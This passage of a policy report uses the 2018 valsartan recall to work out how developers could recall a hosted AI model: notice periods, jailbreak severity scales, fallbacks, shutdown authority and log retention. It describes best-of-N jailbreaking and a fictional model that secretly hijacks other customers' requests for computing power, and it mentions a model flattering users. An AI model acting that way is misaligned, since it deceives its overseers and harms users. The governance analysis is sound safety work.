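Valsartan is an angiotensin II receptor blocker (ARB), a drug that lowers blood pressure by blocking a hormone that narrows blood vessels. In June 2018 a company that sold valsartan in Europe found NDMA in the active ingredient, which was supplied by the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai. NDMA is a chemical that causes cancer in animals and probably in people. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Update on review of valsartan medicines*, Huahai had changed its manufacturing process in 2012. Routine tests did not look for NDMA, so patients may have been taking it for six years.

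Many companies made their pills from Huahai's ingredient, so a fault in one supplier's process led to recalls in many countries. Canada recalled six generic products on July 9, and the first US recall followed on July 13. Tests then detected a related impurity, NDEA, and that autumn companies recalled some batches of two similar drugs, losartan and irbesartan. Germany alone had more than 30 recalls, according to *Impact of angiotensin receptor blocker product recalls on antihypertensive prescribing in Germany* (Rudolph, Enners and colleagues, 2020). About 2.25 million Germans were taking valsartan.

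The amount of NDMA in valsartan tablets varied widely. FDA considers up to 0.096 micrograms a day reasonably safe over a lifetime. Its test results, in *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products*, include one type of tablet with up to 20.19 micrograms, about 210 times that limit, and another with no more than 0.44 micrograms.

Even so, the estimated cancer risk was small. FDA calculated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the recalled batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer over their lifetimes. The European agency's *Sartan medicines* estimated 22 extra cases per 100,000 people, assuming they took the highest dose, made with the most contaminated ingredient, for six years. The two estimates are fairly close. FDA's is equivalent to 12.5 cases per 100,000 over four years, or about 19 over six if the risk grows in proportion to exposure. For comparison,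 about half of people in the EU get cancer at some point.

The European estimate is extrapolated from animal studies and would be very hard to check against patients' records. Pacurariu, Hedenmalm and colleagues (2019), in *Angiotensin II receptor blockers and risk of cancer after contamination with N-nitrosodimethylamine*, calculated for the European agency how large a study would have to be. If 10 percent of people in the study would get cancer anyway, detecting an increase of the expected size would require about 33.6 million people, half of them exposed. The 14 most suitable European databases contained roughly 1.7 million valsartan users. A Danish study gave some support to the low estimate, but it followed patients for only 4.6 years on average, and cancers can take longer to appear.

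### "Keep taking it"

Regulators in several countries told patients not to stop taking valsartan until they had a replacement. The American Academy of Family Physicians passed this on to doctors in *FDA Issues Recall Alert for Some Drugs Containing Valsartan* (2018). FDA later explained in its *Statement on the agency’s ongoing efforts to resolve safety issue* that the risk of stopping "greatly outweighs" the potential risk from traces of the impurity.

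The way companies carried out the US recall made that advice harder to follow. NDCList's *Multi-event July 2018 FDA Recall Valsartan And Hydrochlorothiazide by Prinston Pharmaceutical Inc*, a copy of FDA's enforcement data, lists the recall as class II, which would normally stop at the pharmacy. But Prinston Pharmaceutical recalled all its lots "to the consumer level". A patient could learn in one day that the pills contained a probable carcinogen and that the company wanted them back, and then hear from a doctor that they should keep taking them. The British regulator, MHRA (2019), recalled batches only from pharmacies, which was consistent with its advice that patients continue taking their pills.

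Patients also had trouble finding out whether their pills were affected. FDA noted that prescription bottles do not always show the lot number, so some people probably returned good medicine, and doctors changed prescriptions that were not part of the recall. More patients therefore switched medicines than needed to. FDA knew how many people took ARBs but not how many the recalls had affected.

### What happened to patients in Ontario

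Cynthia Jackevicius, a pharmacy professor, and colleagues used health records from Ontario, Canada, to follow 55,461 people aged 65 or older who were taking recalled valsartan on the day of the recall. Their average age was 76. The researchers compared monthly rates of emergency visits and hospital admissions in the 18 months before the recall with those in the six months after it.

Most patients switched quickly. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Examines Effect of Valsartan Recall* (2019), 73.8 percent had moved to another ARB within a month and 8.8 percent to valsartan that was not part of the recall. But after three months, 10.7 percent had not filled a prescription for any alternative. Some may have raised the dose of another blood-pressure drug they already took. The study had no comparison group, so it is also hard to know how many people of that age would have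 stopped filling prescriptions anyway.

In the first month, emergency visits for hypertension (high blood pressure) rose 55 percent, from 0.11 to 0.17 percent of the group, and then declined. Hospital admissions for hypertension did not change. Healio's *ED visits spike, prescribing patterns change in wake of valsartan recall* (2019) quotes the researchers as unsure whether the visitors had lost control of their blood pressure or only wanted a new prescription. The recall would have burdened patients in either case, but injured them only if they had lost control of their blood pressure.

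The researchers suspected that some patients had deliberately stopped taking the drug. In a report quoted in Global News' *Recalls of blood pressure drug valsartan led to jump in ER visits* (2019), they suggest that news coverage had alarmed people, who may have accepted a period of high blood pressure to avoid a possible carcinogen. That choice would be understandable, but a poor one for most of them.

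The increase in strokes and mini-strokes is more worrying. Emergency visits for them rose by 6 percent and admissions by 8 percent, though most of the increase appeared only in November, four months after the recall. The recall could still be the cause, since untreated high blood pressure can lead to strokes after a delay. But the link is unclear because most patients had been on a new drug for months by then. Rates of heart attack and heart failure stayed about the same.

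### Why did American studies find different things?

*A Retrospective Cohort Study of the 2018 Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls* (Devine, Tadrous and colleagues, 2024) used US insurance records to compare 76,934 people with hypertension who were on valsartan with 509,472 who were on similar drugs that were not recalled. At any point in the six months after the recall, a valsartan user who had not yet had a cardiac event was about 22 percent more likely to have one than a similar person on another drug (hazard ratio 1.22, 95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 1.29). The hazard ratio for hospital, emergency and urgent-care visits of every kind was only 1.02.

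The "cardiac events" behind the 22 percent figure included emergency and urgent-care visits for hypertension, so the figure doesn't measure heart attacks alone. If American patients went to emergency departments for new prescriptions, as some did in Ontario, those visits would raise the ratio even if the patients had no heart damage.

*Adherence, Switches, and Drug Spending After Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls and Shortages* (Kim, Roberts and colleagues, November 2025) is the largest study. It used pharmacy records for 13.8 million Americans on valsartan, losartan or irbesartan and 23.4 million on similar drugs. It applied a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how much each group changed after the recall and subtracts one change from the other. If one group was sicker all along, the subtraction removes that gap, provided the two groups would have followed the same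 trend without the recall.

In the first 90 days after the recall, the share of patients who switched drugs rose by 8.46 percentage points, from about 4 percent a quarter. Kim and colleagues measured adherence as the share of days for which a patient had filled a prescription for one of these drugs. It was about 86 percent before the recall and changed by about half a percentage point or less afterward. Neither patients nor insurers spent noticeably more on the drugs.

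The figure of 8.46 points greatly understates the increase in switching among valsartan users, which was 44 points. Only 23 percent of the 13.8 million patients were taking valsartan, while 72 percent took losartan, which had not yet been recalled.

The adherence finding is also compatible with the Ontario finding that one patient in ten had no replacement. Kim and colleagues stopped following each patient on the last day that a filled prescription covered, so someone who never returned to the pharmacy dropped out of the data instead of lowering the average. A patient who threw away recalled pills in July would also have counted as covered until those pills should have run out. The researchers found that the mix of patients remaining in the data did not change noticeably over time, which makes a large number of dropouts unlikely, though a smaller number could have gone unnoticed.

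The pharmacy records contained no information about patients' health, but the same team had studied that earlier in a smaller group. In *Changes in blood pressure, medication adherence, and cardiovascular-related health care use*, Kim, Roberts and colleagues (2025) compared 86,507 users of the three drugs with 123,583 people on similar ones for 18 months after the recall. They found no significant change in how many had uncontrolled blood pressure. Urgent visits for major cardiovascular problems did not change in the first 90 days either, but rose by 1.4 per 1,000 patients, or about 9 percent, in each later quarter.

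That result casts some doubt on the hazard ratio of 1.22. Devine and colleagues made the two groups similar on recorded characteristics, but their main comparison covers only the months after the recall. If valsartan users already had more cardiac events than people on other drugs, some of the 22 percent difference would have existed without a recall. In the larger study, patients on the three drugs were older than the comparison group, took more kinds of blood-pressure medicine and were more likely to have a cardiologist as their main prescriber. Statistical matching can correct for such differences only as far as the records capture them.

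For a few weeks, the recall probably sent a small number of extra people to emergency departments, but most patients were unharmed. The evidence on strokes and heart attacks is less clear. The Ontario increase and the later rise in Kim and colleagues' smaller study both suggest some delayed harm. But if missed medicine was the cause, more patients would probably have had uncontrolled blood pressure, and the smaller study did not find that.

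### Emergency visits and cancers

In Ontario, emergency visits for hypertension rose from about 61 a month before the recall (0.11 percent of 55,461 patients) to about 94 in the first month after it (0.17 percent). This increase of about 33 visits gives a measure of the recall's harm that can be compared with the harm from the drug.

If all 55,461 patients had taken the highest dose of the most contaminated valsartan every day for six years, the European estimate of 22 cancers per 100,000 people implies about 12 extra cases over their lifetimes. That estimate covers only NDMA. Pacurariu and colleagues put the worst case for both impurities at 29.5 per 100,000, or about 16 cases. The real number is almost certainly lower, because many patients took smaller doses or pills from other suppliers, and people in their seventies have less time to develop a slow-growing cancer.

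Subtracting 12 from 33 does not show that the recall did more harm than good, because a cancer is far worse than a trip to the emergency department for a prescription. The visits were also counted from hospital records, whereas the cancers were calculated using pessimistic assumptions.

More importantly, the 12 cancers would come from pills that the patients had already swallowed, so the recall could only prevent harm from further exposure. If the risk grows steadily with each pill, another year on the same valsartan would have added at most about two cancers in the Ontario group, and another month about 0.17. Two more cancers a year is a good reason to take the drug off the market when clean versions are available, but 0.17 is too small to justify hurrying anyone off the pills before a replacement was ready. The regulators' advice was therefore right, and at least some of the 33 visits were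 probably avoidable.

Jackevicius blamed the recall system for the rise in emergency visits for hypertension. According to The Hospitalist's *ED visits for hypertension in month after the 2018 recall spiked 55%* (2019), regulators in the United States and Canada notify doctors, who don't know which of their patients have the recalled product. Jackevicius argued that pharmacies know this from their lot numbers, and that pharmacists should be able to exchange the pills themselves. The FDA was less confident in pharmacy records and said pharmacists had also struggled to tell which pills were affected. But the proposal would spare patients a visit to a doctor or hospital, and pharmacists could explain why patients should keep taking the old pills until the exchange.

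### What limited the harm

The recall went as well as it did largely because patients could switch to similar drugs. Other ARBs work much like valsartan, many are cheap generics, and doctors already knew how to prescribe them. Some companies' valsartan was also uncontaminated. By 2019, FDA had identified 43 ARB products with no trace of these impurities. *A collaborative study of the impact of N-nitrosamines presence and ARB recall* found that most patients in Germany who switched went to candesartan, another ARB. Valsartan's share of ARB use there fell by half.

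Kim and colleagues also attribute the steady adherence to the available alternatives, and warn that other shortages may turn out differently. They contrast the ARBs with leucovorin, a drug that protects cancer patients from side effects of chemotherapy. When it ran short, more patients had to switch from the generic to an expensive branded version. The importance of substitutes is an inference, since valsartan has never been recalled with no other ARB on sale, but it is hard to see how 84 percent of the Ontario patients could otherwise have filled a new prescription within a month.

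A substitute is useful only if patients can get it. In the first 90 days, switching rose by 9.5 percentage points among Americans on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. It rose by 3.4 points among people who paid cash and 2.5 points among those on traditional Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. Part of the gap may reflect which of the three drugs each group was taking, since few losartan users switched. But people who have to pay for another appointment and another bottle of pills also have a reason to delay switching.

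The substitute must also be free of the defect that caused the recall. Losartan was an obvious alternative to valsartan, but companies later had to recall some of it for the same kind of impurity. Patients who had already switched could have faced a second change within months. The damage stayed small because losartan's contamination was much milder. The highest NDMA level that Pacurariu and colleagues list for losartan is less than a six-hundredth of the highest for valsartan, and almost no losartan users switched after its recall. Moving customers from a recalled AI model to an older one by the same developer carries a similar risk, because the older model may have the same defect.

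A replacement AI model is also harder to judge than a replacement drug. Doctors know roughly what dose of candesartan replaces a given dose of valsartan, but each customer has to test a new model on its own tasks.

Valsartan users also had pills at home, which gave them days or weeks to see a doctor even after pharmacies had cleared their shelves. Customers of a hosted model lose access as soon as it stops, so they have time to switch only if the developer keeps it running for them.

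Waiting was reasonable with valsartan because its risk built up slowly and fell on the same people who benefited from the drug. Waiting would be a mistake with a model that criminals were using against other people.

| | Cars | Drugs | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Identification numbers and state registration, but addresses go out of date | Lot numbers, which patients' bottles often lack | An account for each direct customer, but resellers' customers may be unknown to the developer |
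| Substitutes | A loan car, if the dealer offers one | Often a similar drug, though patients may need a new prescription | Other models, which customers must test and which may share the defect |
| Use while waiting | Usual, except under a "do not drive" warning, which nobody enforces | Usual in class II and III recalls | Impossible after a shutdown, possible under a restriction |
| Completeness | About 73 percent of vehicles in recalls that began in 2024 | Companies estimate the stock left in the supply chain, but not the number of patients affected | Potentially total within minutes, if every partner with the weights acts |

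## How should a developer carry out a recall and move its customers?

A developer that decides to recall a model also has to decide how long to keep it running after the announcement. Notice gives customers time to move, but the model can go on doing harm in the meantime. A simple formula combines the two costs:

total cost = hT + D(T)

T is the notice period in days, h is the expected harm from each day of continued use, and D(T) is the cost of the disruption to customers, which falls as the notice gets longer. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.

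Suppose disruption would cost customers $30 million with no notice, $18 million with 7 days and $6 million with 60. The total cost, in millions of dollars, then depends on h as follows:

| Expected harm per day | No notice | 7 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | 30 | 18.7 | **12** |
| $1 million | 30 | **25** | 66 |
| $3 million | **30** | 39 | 186 |

The cheapest choice is to shut the model down after 60 days if it does $0.1 million of harm a day, after 7 days if it does $1 million, and immediately if it does $3 million.

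The developer needs only a rough estimate of the daily harm, h. The first week of notice saves customers $12 million, or about $1.7 million a day, so it is worthwhile only if h is lower than that. The next 53 days save another $12 million, or about $0.23 million a day. The developer would therefore choose 7 days of notice for any h between $0.23 million and $1.7 million.

The disruption costs are uncertain too, because notice saves money only if customers act on it, and most of the programmers in Kim's study moved late. If a week's notice saved $6 million instead of $12 million, immediate shutdown would become the best choice once the harm from keeping the model running reached about $0.86 million a day.

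A restriction can change the answer by lowering h. If blocking all questions about computer security cut the harm from $3 million a day to $0.2 million, 60 days' notice would cost $18 million, compared with $30 million for an immediate shutdown. The restriction would be worthwhile if it cost customers less than the $12 million difference.

The formula is much less useful when the harm could be catastrophic. Suppose a model might help someone cause a $100 billion disaster. If the chance is one in a million each day, the expected harm is $100,000 a day and the formula gives 60 days' notice. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $10 million a day and the developer should withdraw the model immediately. Nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to tell those two cases apart. The announcement may also raise h by making attackers hurry. And the formula treats all losses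 as interchangeable, although a customer can recover from a week of lost work and the victims of an engineered virus may not.

When credible evidence points to a catastrophic danger, it makes more sense to suspend the model first and investigate afterward, since the developer can reverse a suspension. But people can imagine almost any flaw causing a catastrophe, so the developer also needs a way to judge which flaws are serious.

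### Scoring how serious a flaw is

On June 30, 2026, the day before Fable 5 returned to the public, Anthropic proposed judging each jailbreak by four criteria:

1. Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
2. Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the same technique works for.
3. Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
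4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

In a later draft, Anthropic turned these criteria into a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on each criterion and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the assessor stops scoring. The assessor can raise the provisional level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that nobody can fix the flaw soon, which is also when a developer is most likely to need a recall.

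The score depends on what other tools exist at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have scored high. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

This is sensible for a recall decision, because withdrawing one model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if several companies' models share a dangerous ability, each company can point to the others and score its own jailbreak at zero, even if withdrawing all the models would make people safer. The scale also covers only jailbreaks that someone has found. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 gave attackers nothing new, so it would probably have scored zero. That score would not have addressed officials'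 fear that a worse bypass would follow.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes different criteria. One of them, "depth", has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's list and concerns whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. CNAS wants US government agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and score it. A common industry scale may come first. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed one in November, modeled on the system security experts use to rate software flaws.

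A developer still has to decide how to respond to each score. CNAS lists responses of increasing severity: patching the jailbreak, changing the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and cutting off public access. It does not specify which score should lead to which response. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but it has not tied any score to withdrawing a model. A reasonable threshold for withdrawal would be a top score when no restriction can reliably block the attack within hours.

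Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, and neither it nor CNAS's criteria would help with a model that deceives its users or flatters them into bad decisions, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did. The developer needs separate thresholds for those dangers. The developer also has an interest in a low score, which is a good reason to involve outsiders. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from the programs researchers use to report flaws. Anthropic's program for Fable 5 is more open, since anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, but it accepts only cybersecurity jailbreaks and pays nothing.

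### The customer register and the fallback

Before anything goes wrong, the developer should have a register of who depends on the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest dividing customers into individual subscribers, commercial users and safety-critical users, such as the makers of mental health apps. The register should rank customers by the harm an outage would do rather than by what they spend, because losing the model can do more harm at a small ambulance service than at a large advertising agency.

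Each entry should state what the customer uses the model for, what its fallback is, and whom to call at night. The developer also needs a record of every partner that runs the model or holds a copy of its weights. Customers may exaggerate their importance to get an earlier warning, so the developer could ask those in the top group to show that they have practiced switching to their fallback.

A fallback model must not have the defect that caused the recall. The developer can check for a known jailbreak by trying it on the fallback, but a flaw in the model's own behavior may take much longer to rule out. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional cases, a model working on an antiviral drug gets the extra computing power it needs by secretly replacing other customers' requests with pieces of its own task. The company shuts the model down and does not bring back any earlier version until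 it knows whether earlier versions could do the same. Safety-critical customers therefore need a second fallback, either another company's model or a manual process.

The fallback also needs enough computing capacity. Suppose the recalled model handles 10,000 requests a second at busy times and the fallback has room for only 4,000 more. After shutting down the recalled model, the developer can load the fallback onto the computers that ran it. Until then, 6,000 requests a second will fail, and the developer should reserve the available capacity for the customers at the top of the register. The freed computers won't help customers who switch to a rival's model instead, and the rival may also be short of capacity.

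The developer should rehearse all of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* advises companies to write response plans, test how staff escalate problems to decision-makers, and build relationships with outside experts in advance. It also warns that a legal duty to report incidents does not make a company able to handle them.

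### Who decides, and whom to tell first

Somebody must have the authority to switch the model off at any hour. In O'Brien and colleagues' antiviral case, the head of the security team has this authority under the company's response plan, and orders the shutdown at about 5 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep. Real companies may be less prepared. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied public documents about how developers control the AI systems they use internally. They found a named role with the power to expand a deployment but none with the power to shrink it.

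O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line could pull a cord to stop production. Giving every employee that power over a model used by thousands of businesses would cause too many false alarms. As a compromise, a developer could let any employee demand an urgent review, let the security officer on duty suspend the model for up to a day, and require senior executives to approve a longer suspension.

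Automatic alarms are faster but can miss a lot. In the antiviral case, the company temporarily shuts off most access when users mark 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory. At first about 15 percent of answers are wrong, but only a tenth of those reach a person who can complain, and the rest go to other software. Even if people complained about every wrong answer they received, they would flag only 1.5 percent of all answers. The alarm would not go off until the share of wrong answers had doubled to 30 percent.

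In a recall, the developer should telephone safety-critical users first, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. It can reach the others by email, on their account pages and through a public announcement. If the shutdown is immediate, safety-critical users may get a head start of less than an hour, because a longer one gives the news time to leak. The notice should include every name and alias of the affected model, when it will stop, what will replace it and when the developer will next report on its possible return. The developer should share details of the jailbreak only with the authorities and with other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

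Resellers need special attention because many keep their own timetables for retiring models. UiPath, which sells office automation software, offers its customers other companies' models. When it retires one, it automatically moves the products it manages to a replacement. If customers have connected a model themselves, their settings stop being valid and, as a last resort, UiPath switches them to a model it has chosen. This is convenient in a retirement, but in a recall each reseller has to stop the model at the same hour as the developer and then warn its own customers.

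### An error message or another model?

When a request arrives for a recalled model, the developer can return an error or send the request to the fallback.

An error shows the customer that something has changed, unless their software hides it. But it also stops the customer's product until somebody repairs it, and in Kim's data many repairs took months. Automatic rerouting keeps the product running, which greatly helps a small business with no programmer on duty. But the customer may not notice that another model is answering, and the new answers may be worse or in a format that the software misreads. UiPath strongly recommends testing the replacement in advance, even for customers who get it automatically. Customers will not have time to do this during a recall, so they need to have tested a fallback beforehand.

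When a developer recalls a model, it can return an error to customers' requests or reroute them to another model. The better choice depends on whether a wrong answer would do more damage than no answer. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patients' records should usually get an error, because doctors can read the records themselves and an untested model might leave out an allergy. Requests from a travel site's chat assistant should usually be rerouted. The developer could let customers choose when they sign up, with rerouting as the default except for safety-critical uses.

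Rerouting is safer if the customer can see it, as Fable 5's users can when Opus 4.8 answers instead. For business software, every response should include the name of the model that produced it, so the customer's program can raise an alarm when the name changes. The developer could also return errors for a few minutes at announced times during the first week. Owners who had missed the emails could then notice the change before it did much damage.

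### Should critical users keep the recalled model?

Patients taking recalled valsartan were right to continue until they had a substitute, and some AI customers have a similar case for keeping a recalled model until they can replace it. If the danger comes from criminals misusing the model, a hospital's requests add almost nothing to it. The developer could then apply the notice formula to the hospital alone. Because h would be very small and the disruption large, the formula would justify a longer notice period than other customers get.

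That reasoning fails if the model's own behavior is the problem. In O'Brien and colleagues' antiviral case, the company lets only a few essential users keep access after the automatic shutdown. About 15 percent of the answers they receive are still wrong, and they are the customers whom wrong answers would harm most.

Even if the danger is misuse, attackers may break into the approved accounts, as the company feared in the airborne rabies case. Keeping the model running for anyone also means keeping a copy of the weights on working computers, where someone could steal them. Once there is a list of exceptions, other customers will lobby to join it, and any company that gets on it gains an advantage over rivals that do not.

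Continued access is therefore reasonable only for a customer with no safe fallback, and only when the danger comes from other users. It should expire after a few days unless a senior executive renews it. The model should accept requests only from the customer's own system and only for the approved task, and the developer should monitor those requests closely. A customer that needs the exception for more than a week or two probably had no working fallback plan.

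### Remedies and the model's return

Customers who paid in advance should get a refund for the time they could not use the model, but this may be only a small part of their loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving individual subscribers credit toward future use and paying commercial customers for business losses caused by the recall. The second proposal could be very expensive. In the notice example, full compensation for an immediate shutdown would cost $30 million, and the prospect of paying it might make the developer slower to recall a model.

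The developer can also help in less expensive ways. It could offer the fallback free for a month, pay for the computing needed to test it, and lend engineers to safety-critical customers. Businesses that have committed to buying a fixed amount of use should be able to cancel if the recalled model is not back by a stated date. These measures would not fully compensate customers, but they would reduce their losses instead of only paying for them.

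Before the model returns, outside testers should try the original attack and variations on it against the repaired version. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, and they advise retiring it permanently if no reliable fix exists. The developer should also investigate why its pre-release tests missed the problem.

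A fix can break customers' products even if it solves the safety problem. For example, Fable 5's new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often. The developer should offer the repaired model under a new version name and let customers test it before they switch. Moving them back automatically would be a second unannounced change in a few weeks, and some customers will prefer to stay with the replacement.

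### What the contract must already say

Many of these steps depend on rights and duties that the developer cannot negotiate during an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend clauses that permit restrictions and shutdowns, require backup plans for critical uses, and make exceptions to guaranteed levels of service. A contract that supports the whole procedure would need these terms:

| Term | What it prevents |
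|---|---|
| The developer may restrict or withdraw the model immediately for safety reasons | A customer treating the recall as a breach of contract |
| Penalties for missed service guarantees do not apply during a safety recall | Growing penalties that push the developer to bring back a dangerous model |
| Safety-critical customers must maintain and practice a fallback | A hospital or power company discovering that it has no alternative |
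| The customer chooses an error or rerouting, and can test the fallback in advance | An untested model taking over without the customer's knowledge |
| Resellers must stop the model at the same time and pass on the notice | The dangerous model staying available through another company |
| Refunds, practical help and the right to cancel follow a fixed schedule | Months of argument over what each customer is owed |

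A developer could abuse the exception to service guarantees by calling an ordinary technical failure a safety recall to avoid paying. The contract should limit the exception to cases that the developer reports to a regulator or an independent reviewer. It should also require the developer to give customers a reason, even if the developer has to leave out the technical details.

### One recall and four customers

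Suppose the model in the notice example causes an expected $3 million of harm a day because someone has posted a prompt that makes it write working attacks on factory equipment. At 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the developer's security team confirms that the prompt works. The team tightens the filters, but attackers get around them by changing a few words. At 10:15 the officer on duty orders a recall, and staff start telephoning the safety-critical customers. At 11:00 the developer and its resellers switch the model off. Waiting those 45 minutes adds about $94,000 in expected harm, but is worthwhile if it gives hospitals time to prepare.

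**The hospital** uses the model to summarize patients' records for its emergency doctors. It gets a call at 10:20 and brings in extra staff to read the records. Because the danger comes from other people's misuse, the developer lets the hospital keep using the model for three days, through a connection that accepts only requests from the hospital's records system. That access ends on Friday, and doctors work without summaries while the hospital tests the fallback on old cases. On day 12 the hospital approves the fallback, provided a doctor checks each summary.

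**The bank** uses the model to sort fraud alerts. It has chosen to receive errors rather than a substitute model, because its rules forbid using a model that its risk department has not approved. At 11:00 the alerts start piling up, and employees review the largest transactions first. The bank had approved a rival company's model as a backup in the spring, and that model is handling half of the alerts by evening and all of them by Friday. When the recalled model returns, the bank stays with the rival, since switching back would require another approval. The bank gets a refund for its prepaid usage.

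**The software firm** has ten employees and sells a tool that reads invoices. It bought access through a reseller and chose rerouting. Nobody at the firm notices the recall on Tuesday, because the tool keeps working and the reseller's warning goes to a contractor who left last year. On Thursday customers complain that totals are missing, because the fallback formats its answers differently. A programmer fixes the instructions in an afternoon, but the firm has to process two days of invoices again. The developer's credits cover the extra use of the model but not the employees' time.

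**The chat user** talks to the model every night about a divorce. On Tuesday evening the app shows a notice that the model is unavailable for safety reasons, that an older one is answering, and that the developer will decide within three weeks whether to bring the first one back. The notice also links to a crisis line. The user finds the older model colder and stops chatting for a few days before trying again.

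On day 21, after outside testers fail to get past the new safeguards, the developer announces that the model will return. It comes back on day 24 under a new version name. The hospital begins testing it but keeps using the fallback. The software firm tries it on a month of old invoices and switches to it on day 30. The chat user goes back on the first night, and the app warns that some answers may be different.

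## What should happen to the data, the fine-tuned models and the weights?

After switching off a model, a developer still has its weights, customers' fine-tuned models and a record of what people typed. Customers still have the model's answers, and other models may have been trained on those answers. Deleting everything would protect people's privacy and prevent theft, but it would also destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

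| Material | Who needs it | Whom it endangers | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Investigators, courts and people the model harmed | Users, if their private conversations leak | 90 days after the recall, longer for dangerous conversations and legal claims |
| Fine-tuning data and other customer material | The customer, to rebuild elsewhere | People whose details are in it | A year, unless the customer deletes it sooner |
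| Past outputs | Customers and the people they made decisions about | The same people, if errors stay in their records | As long as anyone can challenge the decision |
| Models trained on the outputs | Their developers and users | Their users, if the defect passed to them | As long as they pass tests for the defect |
| Weights | Investigators and safety researchers | Anyone an attacker could harm with a stolen copy | Until all inquiries end, then subject to yearly review |

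These periods are proposals, because the binding rules that Perez examined do not fully settle the question.

### Usage logs

After a recall, investigators need the usage logs, which contain customers' prompts and the model's answers, to find out who exploited the flaw, how often, and whom to warn. Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards.

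For this reason, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied even to businesses whose contracts had let them use Claude with no retention. By default, Anthropic's employees cannot read these logs. A few approved reviewers can open a conversation in cases such as an automated warning, and a tamper-proof record shows each time they do. The company deletes the logs after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

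Many companies in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's response, an alternative that lets a customer store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still searches the logs for misuse, but sends its warnings to the customer's staff. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30 days was still the default for Fable 5 and its successors in November 2026, though eligible customers could temporarily opt out.

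Storing logs with customers protects confidentiality but could slow a recall investigation. The developer might have to ask hundreds of companies for their records, including any company whose employee had misused the model. Contracts should require customers to stop deleting logs once a recall begins and to let the developer search those logs for signs of the defect.

Keeping logs for 30 days was long enough for Fable 5, because the model was online for only three days before the shutdown and returned before its first logs were due for deletion on July 9. But if a developer recalled a model that had been in use for a year, 30 days of logs would cover only the last 8 percent of that time. More of those logs would be deleted each day after the shutdown, and none would be left after a month.

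In the United States, a developer may have to stop deleting logs. Password Protected's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026) explains that the duty to preserve evidence begins once a company can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. A company that has just recalled a dangerous model will often be able to anticipate one.

In a copyright case against OpenAI, this duty overrode the company's promise to users that it would erase deleted chats within 30 days. News publishers suing OpenAI wanted it to keep those chats as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say whether it would. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete,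 even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion.

In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, Lightcap (2025) called the newspaper's demand an overreach that conflicted with OpenAI's privacy commitments. The order to keep logs did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025. It continued to store some logs from April to September, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

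In January 2026, a district court upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs with identifying details removed (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). In July, the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that the company had hidden and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, Associated Press, 2026). The allegation gives developers another reason to document what they delete.

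In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) advised AI companies to build controls that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. With such controls, a developer could pause deletion for the recalled model's logs alone and move them to a store that only investigators can open. It should tell users that it has done so, because some will have deleted conversations believing they would soon be gone.

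Investigators could then search all the logs automatically for the defect, keep the matches and a random sample of the rest, and delete everything else after 90 days unless a court objects. They could use the sample to estimate how common the problem was. If one answer in 1,000 was dangerous, 100,000 random conversations would contain about 100 dangerous answers, enough to measure the rate to within about 20 percent. But a sample can't identify everyone who was harmed, so investigators would have to finish the full search before deleting anything.

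### Fine-tuned models and embeddings

Most fine-tuned models can't run without the model they came from. A common training method, called LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small correction to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula:

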